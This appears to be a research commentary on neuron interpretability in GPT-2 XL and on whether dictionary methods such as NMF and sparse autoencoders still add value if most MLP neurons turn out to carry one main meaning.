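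Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The standard for calling a neuron interpretable matters more than the sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way on the 70%. The rest of the increase could come from better tools, a more generous definition or both, and thezvi warns against reading the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison.

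The same problem affects dictionaries, since researchers also name NMF and SAE features by looking for a theme in their strongest examples. If 90% of neuron poles count as interpretable under a loose standard, a high percentage for NMF or SAE features under that standard is not evidence that the dictionary helped. Neurons and features need the same blind test, preferably one that measures how well their names can be used to predict activations on new inputs.

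Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as those an SAE learns, and they use the neurons to trace how a model computes its output. This weakens one of the main reasons for training an SAE on MLP layers.

Dictionaries would still be useful if neurons were clean, because they can group neurons that work together as well as separate the meanings of an ambiguous neuron. Cammarata's claim, if correct, mostly removes the need to separate meanings. Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that neurons may mean something different in combination, which concerns grouping. The neurons shared by the features for days of the week are an example. A list of accurate labels for each neuron wouldn't show which neurons are active together.

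If most neurons each serve one function, methods that express features in terms of neurons become more attractive. A researcher could read a sparse NMF or semi-NMF feature as a short list of neurons that already have descriptions, whereas an SAE feature in the residual stream has no such list. Splitting each neuron's positive and negative activations into separate columns would allow plain NMF on a language model, though the split would distort the reconstruction error.
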